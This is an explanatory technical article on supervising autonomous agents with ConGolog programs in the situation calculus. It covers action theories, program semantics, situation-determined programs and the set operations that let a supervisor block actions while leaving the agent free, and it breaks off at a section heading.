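# Supervising autonomous agents with high-level programs in the situation calculus

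## What are the situation calculus and ConGolog?

Agent supervision is a way of keeping an autonomous agent, such as a robot or a travel-booking program, within limits without rewriting it. One program describes everything the agent might do, and a second describes which behaviours are acceptable. A supervisor blocks actions that would lead to unacceptable behaviour and otherwise leaves the agent free to choose. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise (2012) set out this scheme in *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog*.

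Both programs use ConGolog, a language whose basic instructions are actions in the world, such as picking up a box, rather than operations on a computer's memory. ConGolog is based on the situation calculus, a logic for describing worlds that change when somebody acts. John McCarthy introduced the situation calculus in 1963, and Raymond Reiter later gave it the form that work on supervision uses. Researchers still build on both the logic and the language. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) takes its class of programs from the 2012 paper. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) start from the same definitions, then ask whether the language model GPT-4o can simplify the description of a planning problem.

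### Actions, situations and fluents

In the situation calculus every change comes from an action. If *o* is some object, then use(o) and repair(o) are actions. The constant S0 stands for the initial situation, in which nothing has happened yet, and do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. So the term

```
do(repair(o), do(break(o), do(use(o), S0)))
```

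stands for the situation in which an agent has used o, o has broken, and the agent has repaired it. The order runs from the inside out, which is hard on the eyes, so most authors write do([use(o), break(o), repair(o)], S0) instead.

A situation is a history of actions, although the word suggests a snapshot of the world. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in their survey *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, list a basic axiom that makes two situations identical only if they consist of the same actions in the same order. If an object breaks and is then repaired, it may be exactly as good as before, but the situation is a new one. Banihashemi (2017), in the dissertation *Online and Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, describes situations as a tree with S0 as its root, where each action leads to a different child and exactly one path leads from the root to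 any given situation.

Fluents describe the condition of the world. They are properties whose truth can change from one situation to the next, and by convention the situation is their last argument. For example, Broken(o, s) means that o is broken in situation s. Broken(o, s) may be false while Broken(o, do(break(o), s)) is true.

The predicate Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s. Whoever models a domain writes one precondition axiom for each type of action. For example, in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque, 2000), an agent can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, it is next to the object, and the object is not heavy.

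### What an action leaves unchanged

The effects of an action are easy to state. For example, if x is fragile, then x is broken after the agent drops it. The frame problem is the difficulty of also stating everything the action leaves unchanged. Dropping a cup does not change its colour, but the axiom about breakage does not imply this, so a reasoner with only that axiom cannot work out what colour the cup is afterwards. One could add a separate axiom for every case in which an action does not affect a fluent, but with A actions and F fluents this takes on the order of 2 × A × F extra axioms, which are tedious to write and slow down automated proof badly.

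Reiter's solution is to collect everything that can affect a given fluent, assume that the collection is complete, and write a single successor state axiom for that fluent. The general form is

```
F(x, do(a, s))  ≡  Π⁺(x, a, s)  ∨  ( F(x, s) ∧ ¬Π⁻(x, a, s) )
```

where Π⁺ covers all the ways in which an action can make F true and Π⁻ covers all the ways in which it can make F false. In words, F holds after action a exactly when a made it true, or it was true already and a did not make it false. In the example that De Giacomo and colleagues work through, an object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or a bomb next to it exploded, or it was broken before and the action was not repairing it. Persistence comes out of the last clause without any frame axioms.

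Under the completeness assumption, if the modeller forgets that frost can crack a cup, the theory entails that the cup will not crack in frost, rather than leaving the question open.

### A small domain in full

The 2012 paper uses a toy domain of objects that an agent can use, repair and discard, and that may break. De Giacomo and colleagues describe the domain in one sentence and omit the axioms as straightforward. Initially, infinitely many objects are available and unbroken. An object remains available until the agent discards it, the agent can use any available, unbroken object, and a broken object stays broken until someone repairs it. One way to write the axioms is as follows, where x, a and s range over all objects, actions and situations.

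```
Initial situation
  Available(x, S0) ∧ ¬Broken(x, S0)

Preconditions
  Poss(use(x), s)      ≡  Available(x, s) ∧ ¬Broken(x, s)
  Poss(break(x), s)    ≡  Available(x, s) ∧ ¬Broken(x, s)
  Poss(repair(x), s)   ≡  Available(x, s) ∧ Broken(x, s)
  Poss(discard(x), s)  ≡  Available(x, s)

Successor state axioms
  Broken(x, do(a, s))     ≡  a = break(x) ∨ ( Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x) )
  Available(x, do(a, s))  ≡  Available(x, s) ∧ a ≠ discard(x)
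```

The paper's description specifies only the precondition of use(x). The other three preconditions are reasonable choices, but others are possible. With the ones chosen here, an agent can throw away a broken object but cannot repair one that isn't broken.

Two more sets of axioms complete a basic action theory, or D for short. One consists of general axioms about situations. The other consists of unique name axioms, by which use(x) and repair(y) are never the same action, and repair(x) and repair(y) are the same action only if x and y are the same object. The successor state axioms depend on the unique name axioms. For example, to conclude that using o1 leaves o2 broken, one has to know that use(o1) is not repair(o2).

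Suppose we want to know whether the agent can use o again after the history [use(o), break(o), repair(o)]. The precondition axiom requires o to be available and unbroken. The latest action was repair(o), so by the successor state axiom o is broken only if repair(o) = break(o), which the unique name axioms rule out, or if repair(o) ≠ repair(o), which is a contradiction. So o is unbroken. It is available if it was available one action earlier and the latest action was not discard(o). Applying this rule three times leads back to Available(o, S0), which is an initial axiom, so the agent can use o again.

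This procedure, called regression, turns a question about the situation after a given sequence of actions into an equivalent question about the initial situation, S0. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, describe it as a key feature of basic action theories.

The initial axioms can also be incomplete. If we remove the axiom that a particular object o7 starts out unbroken, D entails neither "use(o7) is possible in S0" nor its negation. The theory then describes several possible worlds, which becomes important once agents can sense which one they are in.

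### Programs over actions

The standard way to get behaviour out of such a theory is planning, which means searching for a sequence of possible actions that achieves a given goal. That search quickly requires too much computation. As an alternative, Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997) introduced *Golog*, a programming language over the actions of the situation calculus. A person writes a program that leaves some choices open, and the computer searches only for ways to fill them in. ConGolog adds concurrency to Golog. In supervision, the open choices instead represent the agent's own freedom, and nobody fills them in beforehand.

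The fragment of ConGolog that matters for supervision is small. The letter δ stands for a program.

- **α**, an atomic action, such as use(o).
- **φ?**, a test. Available(o)? succeeds if o is available in the current situation. Programs leave out the situation argument, because it is always the situation the program has reached.
- **δ1; δ2**, a sequence: δ1, then δ2.
- **δ1 | δ2**, a branch: either program, with nothing in the text to settle which.
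- **πx.δ**, a choice of argument: δ for some object x. With infinitely many objects there are infinitely many ways to choose.
- **δ∗**, iteration: δ any number of times, including none.
- **δ1 ‖ δ2**, interleaving: both programs run, and their actions mix in any order. Two actions never happen at once. The program (use(o1); discard(o1)) ‖ use(o2) can therefore run in three ways, with use(o2) at the start, in the middle or at the end.

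The empty program, nil, has nothing left to execute. Conditionals and loops are defined from other constructs. "if φ then δ1 else δ2" is short for [φ?; δ1] | [¬φ?; δ2], and "while φ do δ" is short for (φ?; δ)∗; ¬φ?.

### One step, and permission to stop

Two predicates give these constructs their exact meaning. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) holds if one step of program δ in situation s can lead to situation s′ with program δ′ still to run. Final(δ, s) holds if δ may stop in s. Each construct has its own definition of Trans and Final.

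- **α** can take a step if Poss(α, s) holds. The step leads to do(α, s) and leaves nil. Before that step α may not stop.
- **φ?** never takes a step. It may stop exactly when φ holds in s.
- **δ1; δ2** can take a step of δ1, which leaves the rest of δ1 followed by δ2. If δ1 may already stop, the sequence can take a step of δ2 instead. It may stop only if both parts may.
- **δ1 | δ2** can take any step open to either part, and the other part then drops out. It may stop if at least one part may.
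- **πx.δ** can take any step that δ can take for some object x, and may stop if δ may stop for some x.
- **δ∗** can take a step of δ, which leaves the rest of δ followed by δ∗ again. It may always stop.
- **δ1 ‖ δ2** can take a step of either part, and the other part stays as it was. It may stop only if both parts may.

Each rule is an axiom of the logic. The one for a step of a sequence, for instance, is

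```
Trans(δ1; δ2, s, δ′, s′)  ≡  ( Final(δ1, s) ∧ Trans(δ2, s, δ′, s′) )
                             ∨ ∃γ.( Trans(δ1, s, γ, s′) ∧ δ′ = γ; δ2 )
```

where γ is whatever remains of δ1 after the step.

A program δ can run to completion from s to s′ if some chain of Trans steps leads from s to s′ and the program that remains there is Final. This is usually abbreviated Do(δ, s, s′).

The rule for tests looks odd. In the original ConGolog, a test was a separate step that used up the test and left the situation unchanged. The 2012 paper instead takes its definitions from *Situation Calculus-based Programs for Representing and Reasoning about Game Structures*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce, where a test takes no step and counts as finished whenever its condition holds. By the rule for sequences, φ?; α can then perform α only in a situation where φ is true.

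The change affects which runs a program has. Take

```
( ¬Broken(o)?; discard(o) )  ‖  ( nil | break(o) )
```

where the agent should discard o only if it is sound, and o may or may not break in the meantime. Under the original definitions the test can succeed, o can then break, and the agent can go on to discard a broken object. Under the newer ones nothing can slip in between the test and the action, and the only complete run is discard(o) on its own.

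It also follows that every step performs exactly one action. This suits supervision, because a component that observes only the agent's actions misses no step of its program. Choosing an argument is not a separate event either. Under the rule for πx.δ, the choice shows up in the first action that mentions the chosen object. To preserve this, De Giacomo and colleagues require x to occur as a parameter of some action in δ, rather than only in tests or as the action itself. The 2012 paper is looser and uses πa.a for "any action whatever".

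### The agent program and the supervised loop

The agent program for the toy domain, δi, fits in three lines.

```
δi  =  [ πx. Available(x)?;
         [ use(x); ( nil | [ break(x); repair(x) ] ) ]∗;
         discard(x) ]∗
```

The program picks an available object and uses it any number of times. If the object breaks after a use, the program repairs it before doing anything else. After the last use and any repair it requires, the program discards the object, then either starts again with another or stops. Applying Trans and Final at each step of a short run gives the options at that point.

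| Actions so far | Actions the program permits next | May it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| none | use(x) or discard(x), for any object x | yes |
| use(o) | use(o), break(o) or discard(o) | no |
| use(o), break(o) | repair(o) | no |
| use(o), break(o), repair(o) | use(o) or discard(o) | no |
| use(o), break(o), repair(o), discard(o) | use(x) or discard(x), for any x except o | yes |

The agent can discard an object it has never used, since "as many times as you like" includes zero. After an object breaks, the precondition axioms would let the agent discard it, but the program δi permits only the repair.

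A supervisor restricts the agent's actions beyond what the axioms and the program already require. De Giacomo and colleagues draw this as a loop between the agent and the supervisor. The agent sends the supervisor the sequence of actions executed so far, and the supervisor returns the set of actions it allows next. The agent performs one of these that its own program also permits, adds it to the sequence, and the loop repeats. Because a situation is a history of actions, the sequence is in effect the current situation, and the supervisor can compute from it anything about the world that follows from the axioms.

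Suppose the rule is that the agent may use no object more than twice before discarding it. After [use(o), use(o)] the agent program permits use(o), break(o) and discard(o), and the supervisor allows only the last two. If o then breaks and the agent repairs it, the program permits use(o) and discard(o), and the supervisor allows only discard(o). (Whether a supervisor could have stopped the break is another matter, since some actions are beyond its power to block.)

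The supervisor can forbid actions but never picks the one the agent takes. In the paper's example, a babysitter can forbid a child to go outside without deciding what the child plays indoors. A supervisor that forbids too much can leave the agent stuck. This happens if it blocks repair(o) just after o has broken, because the agent program permits no other action at that point and does not permit the agent to stop.

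## Why constrain an agent with a separate program?

A supervisor takes extra work, since somebody has to write the specification, run it alongside the agent and intercept every action. One reason to use one is that the agent often exists before the rules do. Banihashemi's examples are agents in an organisation, which have to follow its business rules and its privacy and security protocols, and a mobile robot that must not injure anyone. Such rules differ between organisations and change over time. If they are in a separate program, people can replace that program without changing the agent.

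Another reason is to preserve the agent's freedom. A single approved plan is an easy way to make an agent comply, but a delivery robot with only one approved route is stuck if a door along the way is locked, while a robot that may take any route except through the operating theatres can go around. In *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance describe the key challenge as making the agent conform while preserving its autonomy.

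### The babysitter and the child

In the 2012 paper's babysitter example, the child is the agent and the babysitter's rules are the specification. Suppose it has rained and the babysitter doesn't want the child to get muddy. Nobody can prevent the mud once the child is in the garden, so De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the babysitter has to keep the child indoors, even though going outside is not itself a problem. The babysitter's program only needs to mention mud. Together with the child's program and the axioms, it implies that the supervisor must block going outside today. If the axioms make mud possible only after rain, the same specification lets the child out on a dry day. A large part of the appeal is that whoever writes the rule doesn't have to foresee every way the agent could end up breaking it.

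The babysitter can also restrict when the child may stop. A supervised run is complete only when both programs may stop, so the babysitter's program could require the child to put the toys away first. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that one may prefer a babysitter's program that can stop at any point, which leaves the decision to the child, but their results don't require this.

### Generic programs for the web

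The idea of adapting a program by adding constraints came from work on web services. McIlraith and Son (2002), in *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, wanted software to make travel arrangements. They observed that everybody books a trip in roughly the same way, and that the procedure is easy to describe but hard to delegate because it is difficult to pick the options that suit a particular traveller. They proposed writing the procedure once, leaving its choices open, and keeping it in a shared library. Each traveller's agent would then add that traveller's constraints.

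McIlraith and Son added a fluent, Desirable(a, s), alongside Poss(a, s), and let a program perform an action only if both hold. Their example traveller, Marielle, wants to fly only if the drive would take more than three hours, and must not be away on certain dates. The second constraint is about where she will be after buying a ticket, so they use regression to turn it into a condition on the purchase. For those dates, she may only buy a ticket that takes her home. If her constraints change, only the affected Desirable conditions need to be rewritten.

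This works only if the generic procedure leaves some choices open. A fixed sequence of steps leaves nothing to customise, and it fails as soon as one step is impossible. McIlraith and Son added a looser sequence that lets the agent insert extra actions between two steps, for example to pay down a credit card that is over its limit before using it.

In *Decision-Theoretic GOLOG with Qualitative Preferences*, Fritz and McIlraith (2006) took up some constraints on the course of a whole trip that earlier work had left for the future. In their example, a traveller flying from Toronto to Edinburgh would rather never pass through London Heathrow. They write such preferences in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary logic, and translate each formula into a small Golog program. This program runs in step with the booking program, and the two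 must agree on every action, so the combination has exactly the runs that both programs allow. De Giacomo and colleagues use essentially the same operation for supervision when every action can be blocked.

Fritz and McIlraith estimate that an unguided search over dates, airports, flights and hotels would have about 6.2 × 10²¹ combinations to consider. Their system, guided by the generic procedure, considered 36,450 and sent more than 800 queries to Yahoo! Travel.

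Both systems use the constraints to choose a plan, which the agent then carries out, whereas a supervisor leaves the choices open until the agent makes them. Neither system has an action like the mud, which the agent can perform even when the constraints forbid it.

### Control theory for discrete events

The idea of a separate supervisor came from engineering. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory for discrete event systems, whose state changes only when an event occurs, such as a machine finishing a job or failing, or a packet arriving on a network. In Banihashemi's account of the theory, the supervisor and the system it controls, called the plant, interact in the same loop as the supervisor and the agent, and the supervisor enables a set of events at each step.

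The enabled set must always include the uncontrollable events. An event may be uncontrollable because nobody can prevent it, as with a fault, or because it only reports a change in a sensor reading. Designers may also declare an event uncontrollable because it has high priority and the supervisor should never delay it. Banihashemi and colleagues add a reason specific to agents, that some of their behaviour may have to remain autonomous.

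Ramadge and Wonham gave an exact test for whether a supervisor can enforce a given specification, and showed that when it can't, there is a single largest part of the specification that it can enforce. Agent supervision adopts both results. De Giacomo and colleagues thank Wonham in their acknowledgements for discussions that led them to look at agent supervision from this point of view.

### What the situation calculus added

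De Giacomo and colleagues note that virtually all work in Ramadge and Wonham's framework assumes that the plant has finitely many states, though Ramadge and Wonham themselves did not. A finite automaton has a finite list of events, but the toy domain of objects to use, repair and discard has infinitely many actions, because use(o1), use(o2) and so on are all different. A single πx in a program covers them all.

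The situation calculus also describes what is true in a state, whereas a plain automaton only names the state. In the toy domain, each object may be available or not and broken or not, giving four combinations. An automaton for 20 objects, written out in full, therefore needs 4²⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. In the situation calculus, two successor state axioms specify how these properties change for any number of objects.

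Finally, Ramadge and Wonham sort events into controllable and uncontrollable once and for all, while in the 2012 framework the answer can depend on the situation. The fluent Au(a, s) holds when the supervisor cannot block action a in situation s. A modeller could write, for instance,

```
Au(a, s)  ≡  a = getMuddy ∧ InGarden(s)
```

so that the babysitter can still stop a child who is about to tip over a flowerpot indoors. In a finite model this is mostly a convenience, as one could give the event two names, one for the garden and one for the house. With infinitely many objects, whose properties keep changing, renaming is no longer practical.

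These gains have a price. Finite automata come with algorithms that are certain to finish, and richer models in general don't.

### Is a program the right way to write the rules?

De Giacomo and colleagues accept that temporal logic, regular expressions or business rules suit some applications better than a separate program, and point out that people can translate such rules into ConGolog.

It helps to see one rule in several forms. Take the rule that the agent may use no object more than twice.

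```
Program
  [ πx. ( nil | [ use(x); R(x); ( nil | [ use(x); R(x) ] ) ] ); discard(x) ]∗
  where R(x) is short for  nil | [ break(x); repair(x) ]

Temporal logic
  ∀x. ¬eventually( use(x) ∧ next eventually( use(x) ∧ next eventually use(x) ) )

Precondition
  Poss(use(x), s)  ≡  Available(x, s) ∧ ¬Broken(x, s) ∧ Uses(x, s) < 2
```

In the temporal formula, use(x) means that the next action is use(x). In the precondition, Uses(x, s) is a new fluent that counts the uses so far and needs its own successor state axiom.

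The program reads like a procedure, and that is what programs are good at: stages, loops, and things that must happen before the end. But it has to spell out breaking and repairing, which have nothing to do with the rule. It also forbids whatever it does not mention. If somebody later gives the agent an action clean(x), this specification blocks it until somebody edits the program. For a safety rule that may be the right default, and for a customer's preference it is probably a nuisance. One can also write a program that permits everything except what it names, along the lines of

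```
( πa. ( ∀x. a = use(x) ⊃ Uses(x) < 2 )?; a )∗
```

which borrows the counting fluent from the precondition version.

**Temporal logic** works best for rules about "never" and "eventually", and a formula does not constrain anything it does not mention. It is worse at counting, because each further use that a rule permits adds another layer of nesting. It also cannot express some simple patterns. For example, the program (πa.a; report)∗ makes every second action a report, which propositional linear temporal logic cannot express without an extra variable to track odd and even steps.

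The translation into programs has limits too. Fritz and McIlraith translate a formula one step at a time, working out which actions are allowed now and what the formula still requires afterwards, until they reach a preset horizon. They prove that the resulting program has exactly the runs that satisfy the formula up to that length. This is enough for booking a trip, which ends after a few actions, but a supervised agent may loop indefinitely. They also found no obvious way to compute the complement of a program, all the runs it does not have, so they push every "not" in a formula down to individual fluents and actions. The 2012 paper restricts the class of programs and can then define complements directly.

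Constraints written as preconditions are the easiest to enforce, because the action theory rules out the forbidden action. A method of Gabaldon's, which Banihashemi surveys, adds two clauses to every action's precondition: the action is not forbidden, and if any action is obligatory, it is this one. This form works well for rules about the present state, and for rules about the past if one adds fluents to record it.

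Poss then no longer describes what the world allows. For an action that nobody can block, this makes the theory false. If a modeller writes "the child must stay clean" into the precondition for getting muddy, the axioms imply that the child stays clean in a wet garden, when in fact the child gets muddy. The condition belongs on going outside, but the modeller has to work that out by hand, which is supposed to be the supervisor's job. Preconditions also have no natural place for a rule such as "discard everything you have used before you stop", because stopping is not an action.

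**Run-time norm enforcement** comes closest to supervision. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) expresses norms in linear temporal logic and enforces them with a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the states the system may enter next. As in supervision, more permissive guards are better. But these guards work on finite-state systems and can disable any transition, so the problem of the mud does not arise.

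They ask how far ahead a guard has to look. In one of their examples, the system can take either of two paths, one that is always safe and one that leads unavoidably to a violation at the third step. A guard that looks three steps ahead rejects the bad path at the start, but one that looks only two steps ahead lets the system onto it, detects the violation one step later and has no permitted move left. For norms that only exclude certain states, one can instead compute beforehand all the states from which a violation is unavoidable, and then looking one step ahead is enough.

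Norms of the form "eventually p" are harder to enforce. Suppose the system can either wait or move to a state where p holds. However long it has waited, it can still comply, so a guard that allows every compliant run must always let it wait once more, and the system may then wait forever. Alechina and colleagues prove that no guard can enforce this norm without also excluding some compliant behaviour, for example by setting a deadline. The 2012 framework avoids this problem by counting only runs that finish, since a run that never reaches p never becomes complete. This changes which runs are counted more than it solves the problem, because an agent that keeps waiting still never reaches p.

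A program seems a reasonable common format, though other formats are sometimes more pleasant to write in. It handles procedures and conditions for finishing better than the alternatives, and it can easily express most prohibitions once suitable fluents exist.

### Why not build a compliant agent?

Banihashemi says the supervisor's purpose is to customise an agent that already exists. This is a reply to the objection that one could write a new agent that satisfies the specification by design, without the added complexity of a supervisor. Even for a new agent, a separate specification makes the system easier to change, because nobody has to redefine the agent's behaviour when users want something different or the agent moves to a place with different rules.

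Fisher and Hindriks also point out that programmers cannot build in compliance with norms that nobody knows at design time, but they propose that agents themselves reason about the norms and decide whether to comply. Adam and Eiter observe that if a new constraint emerges after an agent has learned its behaviour by trial and error, developers may have to repeat the training, which takes money and especially time. They propose repairing the learned behaviour instead, so that the agent can keep working.

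The case for a separate supervisor is weaker when the rule is permanent and known from the start. If a robot arm must never exceed a certain force, it is probably simpler to build the limit into the arm. The supervisor also isn't fully separate from the agent, because it needs the agent program δi as well as the specification. Without knowing what the agent might do after an action, it can't tell whether to allow that action. One can therefore change the rules without touching the agent, but anyone who changes what the agent can do must also update δi, or the supervisor will make predictions from an outdated program.

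## When is a program the same thing as a set of action sequences?

A supervisor sees only the actions performed so far. To decide what to allow next, it has to infer what remains of the agent's program from those actions, and for some programs this is impossible. Let a, b and c be actions that are always possible, and compare two programs.

```
(a; b) | (a; c)            a; (b | c)
```

Both programs have exactly two complete runs, [a, b] and [a, c]. But an agent running the program on the left commits to one branch when it performs a, so afterwards only b or only c remains. Someone who sees only the action a can't tell which. In the program on the right, b | c remains after a, so the agent can still do either.

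Suppose the specification forbids b. If the agent is running the program on the right, the supervisor can let a happen and then block b, and the agent performs c. With the program on the left, if the agent has already taken the first branch, blocking b leaves it unable to finish, and the supervisor can no longer correct this.

### Situation-determined programs

De Giacomo and colleagues therefore restrict supervision to situation-determined programs, for which the actions so far fix what remains to be executed. If Trans* stands for any number of Trans steps, including none, the definition is

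```
δ is situation-determined in s  iff  no situation s′ and programs γ1 ≠ γ2 satisfy both
    Trans*(δ, s, γ1, s′)   and   Trans*(δ, s, γ2, s′)
```

The condition is that if two ways of running δ from s produce the same actions in the same order, the same program remains. The program (a; b) | (a; c) fails this condition because either b or c can remain in the situation do(a, S0). Later work kept the condition, and *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) adopts it "for simplicity" in domains where the environment influences what an action does.

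A situation-determined program can still leave the agent a great deal of freedom. The agent program δi from the toy domain qualifies even though it can pick any of infinitely many objects, because the first action on an object reveals which one the agent picked. The program (P?; a; b) | (¬P?; a; c) also qualifies, since only one branch is open in any given situation. (This doesn't help an agent that has yet to find out whether P holds, so Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2016), in *Online Situation-Determined Agents and their Supervision*, define a stricter condition for agents that sense.)

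The condition γ1 ≠ γ2 compares programs as they are written. So a | (a; nil) fails the definition, even though the two programs that can remain after action a, (nil) and (nil; nil), behave identically. The definition is stricter here than supervision needs, but a modeller can usually rewrite such a program to satisfy it.

It is easy to write a program that fails without noticing. A natural way to require that φ holds at some point is

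```
(πa.a)∗; φ?; (πa.a)∗
```

which means "do anything, reach a point where φ holds, then do anything". Once φ holds, the next action could belong to either loop, and the actions do not show which. Banihashemi writes a specification of this shape for a traveller who wants the booking program to propose a hotel at some point. One repair is to add a fluent, say Held, that records whether φ has ever been true, and to write (πa.a)∗; Held? instead.

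### Making the choice visible

There is a general method for programs with hidden choices, which is to turn each choice into an action. Banihashemi's example is

```
(option1; a; b) | (option2; a; c)
```

where the first action now shows which branch the agent has taken. The method comes from the 2010 paper on game structures, in which De Giacomo and colleagues define a variant of ConGolog called GameGolog. A named player makes every choice in a GameGolog program, and the choice becomes part of the history. The player performs left or right to choose a branch, pick to choose an argument, and continue or stop at each pass through a loop. When two programs interleave, the player performs left or right before every step. The paper proves that the history then always determines the remaining program. This was a side result at the time, as De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, in *Agent Supervision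 in Situation-Determined ConGolog*, point out.

However, the new program has different runs. [option1, a, b] replaces [a, b], so the specification has to allow for option1, and the modeller has to decide whether the supervisor may block it. Stopping a loop also becomes an action, which it is not in ordinary ConGolog. More seriously, the supervisor has to be able to observe the decision actions. If it can't observe the real agent's decisions, adding option1 to the model gives it information that it won't have in practice.

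### Replacing Trans with a function

Trans is a relation because a program may have several ways to perform an action. A situation-determined program has at most one program left after each action, so a function can replace the relation. The function next(δ, a, s) returns the program that remains after δ performs a in s, or ⊥ (undefined). For an atomic action α, next(α, a, s) is nil if α is the action a and a is possible in s, and ⊥ otherwise. The clauses for sequence, branch and interleaving follow, with next(δ) short for next(δ, a, s).

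```
next(δ1; δ2)  =  next(δ1); δ2     if next(δ1) ≠ ⊥ and ( ¬Final(δ1, s) or next(δ2) = ⊥ )
                 next(δ2)         if next(δ1) = ⊥ and Final(δ1, s)
                 ⊥                otherwise

next(δ1 | δ2) =  next(δ1)         if next(δ2) = ⊥ or next(δ1) = next(δ2)
                 next(δ2)         if next(δ1) = ⊥
                 ⊥                otherwise

next(δ1 ‖ δ2) =  next(δ1) ‖ δ2    if next(δ1) ≠ ⊥ and next(δ2) = ⊥
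                 δ1 ‖ next(δ2)    if next(δ1) = ⊥ and next(δ2) ≠ ⊥
                 ⊥                otherwise
```

These follow the rules for Trans, except that ambiguity gives ⊥. For b ‖ b, either copy of b could take the first step, leaving nil ‖ b or b ‖ nil, so the function returns ⊥. It also returns ⊥ for (a; b) | (a; c) at the first action, so the program cannot move under this function.

De Giacomo and colleagues specify that next should return the remaining program if exactly one program can remain after a, and ⊥ otherwise. For a situation-determined program, ⊥ therefore means that the program cannot perform a, and next gives the same information as Trans.

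The clauses as published don't quite achieve this. For example, (nil | b); b∗ performs b any number of times. The first b can come from either part of the sequence, but the remaining program is nil; b∗ in both cases, so the program is situation-determined. But the sequence clause gives ⊥, because the first part may stop and both parts can perform b. The branch clause avoids this by checking whether the two results are equal, and the same check would fix the sequence clause. The clauses for interleaving and for πx also need this check.

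### Partial, good and complete runs

To follow a whole sequence of actions, apply next repeatedly. Write ε for the empty sequence and ā for any finite sequence of actions.

```
next*(δ, ε, s)   =  δ
next*(δ, aā, s)  =  next*( next(δ, a, s), ā, do(a, s) )
```

Three sets of sequences then describe what δ can do from s.

```
Partial runs    RR(δ, s)  =  { ā | next*(δ, ā, s) ≠ ⊥ }
Good runs       GR(δ, s)  =  { ā | for some b̄, Final( next*(δ, āb̄, s), do(āb̄, s) ) }
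Complete runs   CR(δ, s)  =  { ā | Final( next*(δ, ā, s), do(ā, s) ) }
```

A partial run is any action sequence the program can produce, a good run is one it can still finish, and a complete run is one after which it may stop. Because a situation is a history of actions, "for some b̄" in the definition of good runs means "for some later situation", as Banihashemi notes, so the definition doesn't need a separate theory of sequences.

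Every complete run is good, since b̄ can be ε. Every good run is partial, because if next*(δ, ā, s) were ⊥, it would still be ⊥ after any further actions b̄, and ⊥ is never Final. So CR ⊆ GR ⊆ RR.

All three sets differ for the program a; (b | (c; False?)), where False? is a test that never succeeds.

| Sequence | Partial? | Good? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | yes | no |
| [a] | yes | yes | no |
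| [a, b] | yes | yes | yes |
| [a, c] | yes | no | no |

After [a, c] the program can neither continue nor stop.

The program a; b has the same single complete run, [a, b], and therefore the same good runs, which are the beginnings of complete runs. But [a, c] is not one of its partial runs. So the complete runs alone leave out a program's dead ends. Once the starting situation is fixed, the partial and complete runs together determine everything a situation-determined program can do, namely which actions it can perform after any history and whether it may stop there.

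Some sets of action sequences have no program that produces them. Even with a single action a, there are uncountably many sets of the sequences ε, [a], [a, a] and so on, but only countably many programs, because each program is a finite text.

### Intersection and difference

If programs behave like sets of action sequences, we can combine them like sets. The intersection δ1 & δ2 runs the two programs in step, so both must perform every action.

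```
next(δ1 & δ2, a, s)  =  next(δ1, a, s) & next(δ2, a, s)   if neither is ⊥
                        ⊥                                 otherwise
Final(δ1 & δ2, s)    ≡  Final(δ1, s) ∧ Final(δ2, s)
```

Its partial runs are those that both programs share, and likewise for its complete runs.

The difference δ1 − δ2 runs δ1 but rules out the complete runs of δ2.

```
next(δ1 − δ2, a, s)  =  next(δ1, a, s) − next(δ2, a, s)   if neither is ⊥
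                        next(δ1, a, s)                    if next(δ2, a, s) = ⊥
                        ⊥                                 if next(δ1, a, s) = ⊥
Final(δ1 − δ2, s)    ≡  Final(δ1, s) ∧ ¬Final(δ2, s)
```

For example, suppose we subtract a; b from a; (b | c) to forbid the run [a, b]. If the agent performs a and then c, the subtracted program cannot perform c, so it drops out and the agent may stop. If the agent performs a and then b, the remaining program is nil − nil. It can take no step, and it may not stop either, because the subtracted nil may stop.

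So difference still lets the agent perform b, but the run can then never count as finished. The program δ1 − δ2 has exactly the same partial runs as δ1, so difference cannot block anything without some form of lookahead.

De Giacomo and colleagues treat branching as the union of two programs, which works for complete runs under the original Trans rules. But a; b and a; c are each situation-determined, and their branch is not. A safer union uses the other two operations. Writing U for (πa.a)∗, which permits every possible sequence of actions, the program

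```
U − ( (U − δ1) & (U − δ2) )
```

has every complete run that at least one of δ1 and δ2 has, and it is situation-determined if they are.

### Dead ends and lookahead

The intersection of two programs can get stuck even if neither program does on its own. Both a; b and a; c can always finish, but their intersection gets stuck after a, because one program can then only perform b and the other only c. The sequence [a] is therefore good for both programs but not for their intersection. This contradicts a passing remark in the 2012 paper that a run which is good for both programs is good for their intersection.

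A program δ is non-blocking in s if RR(δ, s) = GR(δ, s), meaning that every partial run can be finished. Programs that can block need lookahead. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues explain in *IndiGolog* that an agent acting in the world may be unable to undo an action it later finds was wrong. In one of their examples, a delivery robot has to serve all its clients within a limited travel distance. If it visits a distant client first, it may not have enough distance left for the others.

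Their solution is a search construct, Σ(δ), which lets δ perform an action only if δ can still finish afterwards.

```
next(Σ(δ), a, s)  =  Σ( next(δ, a, s) )   if for some ā, Final( next*(δ, aā, s), do(aā, s) )
                     ⊥                    otherwise
Final(Σ(δ), s)    ≡  Final(δ, s)
```

Search leaves the complete runs unchanged because every step of a complete run passes the check. It removes the partial runs that are not good. For a; (b | (c; False?)), it blocks c after a and keeps [a, b]. Two programs with the same complete runs therefore have the same runs under search, even if their dead ends differ without it.

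De Giacomo and colleagues say that all programs are non-blocking under search, but a program δ with no complete run is an exception. Search then blocks every action, yet ε is still a partial run, because the program exists before it has done anything. The search program is therefore stuck from the start, as with Σ((a; b) & (a; c)), and the agent should not be started in such a case.

### When the supervisor can block every action

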